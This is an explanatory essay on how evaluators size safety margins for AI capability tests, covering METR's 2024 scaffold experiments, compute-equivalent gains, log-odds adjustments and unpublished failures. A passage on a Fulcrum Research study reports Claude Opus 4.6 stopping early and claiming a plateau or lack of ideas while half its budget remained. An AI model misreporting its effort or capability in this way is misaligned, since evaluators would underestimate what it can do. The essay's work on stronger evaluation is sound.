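METR (2024) included this adjustment in an example protocol for testing whether a model could do serious harm on its own. Evaluators measure the model's score, raise it to allow for further training or some months of extra elicitation, and then compare it with a threshold. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* similarly requires developers who sign the EU's code of practice for advanced AI models to set a safety margin that allows for uncertainties such as under-elicitation and the "historical accuracy of similar assessments". The chapter gives no formula or figure, so each developer has to decide which past cases count and how much to add.

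### METR's 2024 experiments

In March 2024 METR published an early attempt to measure the typical gain. The 195 tasks ranged from repairing a faulty server to answering research questions, and METR had not used any of them to develop its scaffolds. It first ran successive versions of GPT-4 in a basic scaffold with a command line and Python. Then it kept the June 2023 version and improved the scaffold with better prompts, more tools and a second model that chose among eight proposed actions.

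| What changed | Success rate before | Success rate after |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's further training of the raw GPT-4 model | 5% ± 2 | 30% ± 6 |
| METR's improvements to the scaffold | 30% ± 6 | 38% ± 6 |

OpenAI's training had a large effect, but it changed the model's weights, so it isn't elicitation from a fixed model. The effect shows how much an evaluator would miss by testing a model that hasn't been trained to follow instructions. The 8-point gain is closer to what an evaluator of a finished model would miss, but it was not statistically significant. METR tentatively concluded that dramatic improvements are hard to get once a developer has competently trained a model for this kind of work, though it still expected substantial room for improvement.

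More compute probably doesn't explain the 8 points, because every run could use 500,000 tokens and the scores had levelled off by then. The choice of tasks may have inflated both gains, because METR included some task groups only after seeing that a GPT-4 Turbo agent could solve at least one task in each. METR also spent only a day or two on prompts for the raw model, which may have inflated the first gain. On the other hand, it couldn't train the model with full access to the weights, and it left many obvious techniques untried.

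People have since cited METR's 2024 work for more than this study found. *Frontier Lag* credits METR with showing that elicitation makes a much larger difference than the model version. In the March study, the effect of OpenAI's training was only comparable to the gain from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4, and the scaffold's effect was much smaller.

These models are now far out of date, but METR's 2026 comparison found no clear advantage for Claude Code or Codex over its own scaffolds, which suggests that the small gain wasn't specific to GPT-4.

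### Gains as multiples of training compute

Ten points on one benchmark may mean more than ten points on another. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, therefore converted gains from many papers into a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain:

compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C

Here C is the compute used to train the improved model, and C′ is the compute that a model without the improvement would need to reach the same score.

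One of their examples is chain-of-thought prompting, where worked examples in the prompt lead the model to reason step by step. On two sets of maths problems, this helped a version of Google's PaLM model with 62 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) more than switching to the 540-billion-parameter version did. Both versions had trained on the same amount of text, so their training compute was proportional to their size, and the gain was equivalent to using about 9 times as much training compute (540 / 62). Davidson and colleagues warn that this is an overestimate, because the larger model had trained on too little text for its size. They found smaller gains with newer models.

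Most of the techniques Davidson and colleagues surveyed had a gain above 5, but some needed far more compute to run. GPT-3.5 in the LATS scaffold beat GPT-4 with ordinary prompting on the HumanEval programming problems. GPT-4 probably took about ten times as much compute to train, so LATS has a gain of more than 10. Davidson and colleagues estimate that LATS also used about 80 times as much compute per problem. Kapoor and colleagues later found that simple retries matched elaborate scaffolds on the same benchmark, so much of this gain may have come from extra attempts.

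The unit also doesn't work when more training wouldn't help. However large a model is, it can't browse a website without tools, so C′ has no sensible value. For this reason, Davidson and colleagues gave no figure for many scaffolds. They estimated a gain of about 400 for LATS on one set of questions, but they had only two data points for the effect of more training.

Scaffolds have become much more complex since then. Gundlach and colleagues (2026) found that a specialised scaffold sometimes reached the same score as a general one for about a hundredth of the cost. They also found that the gain from a scaffold depends on the model, which makes a typical gain hard to define. Their data don't cover enough time to show how scaffolds have improved or how much room for improvement remains.

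### Adding a gain on the log-odds scale

A margin in percentage points can produce impossible results. If a past gain was 30 points and a new model scores 90%, adding the gain gives an estimate of 120%. The same margin would also raise a score of 2% to 32%, which is a much bigger claim about the model than raising 50% to 80%.

Log-odds avoid the first problem and reduce the second. The odds of success are p / (1 − p), where p is the success rate, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds:

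adjusted log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p)) + past gain in log-odds

In the invented example from earlier, a new scaffold and a larger budget together raised a score from 30% to 60%. The odds rose from 3:7 to 3:2, a factor of 3.5, so the raw gain is ln 3.5, or 1.25. Applying the same gain to a new score of 50%, which has odds of 1:1, gives odds of 3.5:1, or 78%.

But much of the old gain came from the budget. If we credit the scaffold with only its average share of 12.5 points, it raised the old score from 30% to 42.5%, a gain of 0.55 in log-odds. The same gain raises the new score to only 63%. Averaging the two orders of counting in log-odds instead of points gives a gain of 0.52, which also raises the new score to 63%.

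| New score | Add 30 points | Add the raw gain (1.25) | Add the scaffold's share (0.55) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 32% | 7% | 3% |
| 10% | 40% | 28% | 16% |
| 50% | 80% | 78% | 63% |
| 90% | 120% | 97% | 94% |

If the danger threshold were 70%, adding the raw gain to a model's score of 50% would put it over the threshold, but adding only the scaffold's share of the gain would not. The scaffold's share is the right figure to add only if the evaluator already tests with the large budget.

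The log-odds scale makes its own assumption, that a better scaffold multiplies the odds of success by about the same factor whatever the starting score. This fails if the new score of 50% comes from a benchmark where half the tasks are easy and the rest are far beyond the model. It also fails at zero, because multiplying zero odds by any factor gives zero. If a model solves none of 40 tasks, an evaluator can instead start from the highest success rate reasonably consistent with that result, about 7% at 95% confidence. Applying the raw gain raises this to 21%.

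### Choosing comparable cases

Leaked answers, tuning and changed grading distort a margin in the same way as the budget, but the choice of past cases can matter even more. This table applies the log-odds calculation to some gains from earlier sections:

| Past gain | Before and after | Odds multiplied by | New score of 10% becomes | New score of 50% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published InterCode-CTF scores, Gemini 1.0 to GPT-4o | 30%, 95% | 48 | 84% | 98% |
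| GPT-4o on InterCode-CTF, one attempt in each scaffold | 31%, 84% | 12 | 56% | 92% |
| GPT-4 Turbo on SWE-bench, file retrieval to SWE-agent | 1.3%, 12.5% | 11 | 54% | 91% |
| GPT-4 in METR's 2024 scaffolds | 30%, 38% | 1.4 | 14% | 59% |
| TransHarness on DeepSWE | 73.2%, 76.4% | 1.2 | 12% | 54% |

The first row doesn't belong in a base rate, because the model changed. The next two rows keep the model fixed but still imply huge margins, because both old scaffolds were very limited. In the last two rows, the old scaffolds already worked, and the odds rose by less than half.

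An average over all these cases would be of little use, so an evaluator should first ask how good the new evaluation's scaffold is, then look for past cases that began with one of similar quality. A team that has tried several working scaffolds on development tasks is closer to the cases in the last two rows. *Frontier Lag* describes weak elicitation as typical of the academic literature, so a base rate for gains built from first scores in papers will be too high for a careful evaluator.

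### Reasons the true gap may be larger

Correcting past gains only downwards would be a mistake, because some faults make them too small.

Broken tests can hide a better scaffold's successes. In the earlier example where half of the tasks were impossible, broken tests made a 20-point gain look like 10 points. The odds also appeared to grow by a factor of 1.9 instead of 2.3, so using log-odds doesn't remove the error. Contamination can also make a gain look smaller when it raises the first score, as when a 20-point gain shrank to 16 points because the model solved every leaked task with both scaffolds.

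The best published scaffold may also be far from the best possible one. For this reason, one developer quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* treats any single round of elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling".

Better scaffolds may improve performance more on dangerous tasks than on ordinary ones. Companies compete to do well on coding benchmarks, but few people work hard on scaffolds for tasks that could help someone carry out an attack. METR's 195 tasks weren't chosen to be dangerous, and METR thought that dangerous abilities might be further from what OpenAI had already trained GPT-4 to do, which would leave more easy gains. This is plausible, but there is little evidence for or against it because so little work has been done on dangerous tasks.

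Evaluators can still miss much of what recent models can do. In 2026 Fulcrum Research had Claude Opus 4.6 improve a prompt for a smaller model that writes poems. A judge model with hidden preferences scored the poems, and Fulcrum limited how many scores Opus 4.6 could request. Fulcrum then told Opus 4.6 that near-perfect results were possible and gave it general advice about experimenting. It also changed the scaffold so that whenever one copy of the model submitted an answer, a fresh copy took over with a summary of the work so far. The new prompts and scaffold roughly doubled the final score at every limit.

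One reason was that Opus 4.6 tended to stop early when it had a large budget. Telling it to keep working didn't solve this. In 13 of 15 such runs, it claimed to have reached a plateau or run out of ideas, and on average it had used less than half of its budget. The prompt also affected another company's model. At one budget, adding one sentence about what was achievable raised GPT-5.5's score from 0.133 to 0.412.

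Not all of the doubling came from elicitation. The budget limited how many scores the judge gave but not how many tokens the model used, and some of the new scaffolds used more than twice as many tokens. A real user may also not know that a near-perfect result is possible, but the sentence revealed nothing about what the judge liked, so most of its effect was probably elicitation. Fulcrum used one unusual kind of task and five judges, which is enough to show that a simple change can still matter a great deal, but not how often it will.

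### Failed attempts that nobody publishes

A team that tries for a month to raise a model's score and gains nothing usually doesn't publish, so published gains are larger on average than the gains from all attempts. Davidson and colleagues say that researchers may also be tempted to report the benchmarks on which their technique looks best. Researchers are also more likely to include a comparison with larger models when it makes their technique look good, and without that comparison nobody can calculate a compute-equivalent gain.

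Suppose ten teams try to improve on a scaffold. Seven gain nothing, two gain 5 points and one gains 30. The average gain is 4 points, but someone who hears only about the last team will expect 30.

Whether 4 or 30 is the better estimate depends on what the teams tested. If each team tested a different model, most of the models had little hidden capability that a team could find, and 30 is a poor guide to the next model. If all ten teams tested the same model on the same tasks, that model had at least 30 points of hidden capability, minus the part due to luck, even though the other nine teams failed to find it. An evaluator who fears that many attackers will try many methods needs the best result for each model, averaged over models that researchers chose before they knew the results.

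Few published studies provide this. Planned comparisons such as METR's help because they report small and negative gains as well as large ones. METR's elicitation guidelines include a way to build a better record. Evaluators declare in advance that their safety margin is large enough. Another team then tries to beat their score, and someone later checks the model's actual performance against the projection. If evaluators published every such check, including those where the second team failed to beat the score, later evaluators would have a base rate that didn't depend on which results seemed worth publishing.

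### How large should the margin be?

If the margin is too small, a developer may learn only after release that a model is dangerous. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can then restrict access, and Davidson and colleagues suggest that close monitoring could reduce the need for a large margin. But the developer can't recall weights that people have already downloaded or stolen.

A margin that is too large delays useful models and takes staff and money away from more serious risks. It can also make the test useless. If the margin for InterCode-CTF came from the published rise, a model that solved 10% of the tasks would count as solving 84%, and almost every model would set off the alarm.

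How much a false alarm burdens a developer depends on how the developer responds. In its protocol, METR recommends that developers often respond to a worrying score by pausing to build better tests, rather than immediately taking expensive precautions. This makes a large margin less burdensome, though METR warns that developers under pressure might design the new tests to get the result they want.

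We can put the trade-off into a formula. Let M be the cost of missing a dangerous model and F the cost of a false alarm. Treating the model as dangerous is the better choice when the probability that it really is over the threshold is greater than

F / (F + M)

If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the developer should act on a probability of only 10%. The margin should then be the gain that only one in ten comparable cases exceeded, which can be much larger than the typical gain used in the base-rate argument.

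There is a reasonable case for using the raw gain as this cautious estimate. It is simple, and real attackers can buy more compute and make more attempts. The corrections are uncertain, and some of the biases that make gains too small can't be measured. A developer that wants to release a model also has a reason to dismiss past gains as tuning or leaks. METR's guidelines address a similar temptation by barring researchers from lowering a score through their choice of which runs to exclude.

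But using a raw gain as the estimate isn't reliably cautious. The gain is far too large when the model changed between the two scores, and can be too small when the first score was contaminated or the tests were broken. Its size depends on the faults of an old experiment, which are unrelated to how dangerous the new model is or how much harm a mistake would do.

It is therefore better to correct each past case first and then choose a high value from the corrected gains than to leave known errors in the data as a substitute for caution. Evaluators should publish the raw figure beside the corrected one so others can see how much the corrections changed the result. With fewer than about ten comparable cases, the cautious value will be the largest one, and a single badly documented experiment could determine that value.

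In 2024 evaluators could often avoid this problem. METR thought that a model with a time horizon under one hour was unlikely to pose a substantial risk of catastrophe, even after a modest increase in scale. METR now estimates time horizons of many hours for recent models, so evaluators of the strongest models can no longer use that rule. An error in the margin is therefore more likely to change their decision.
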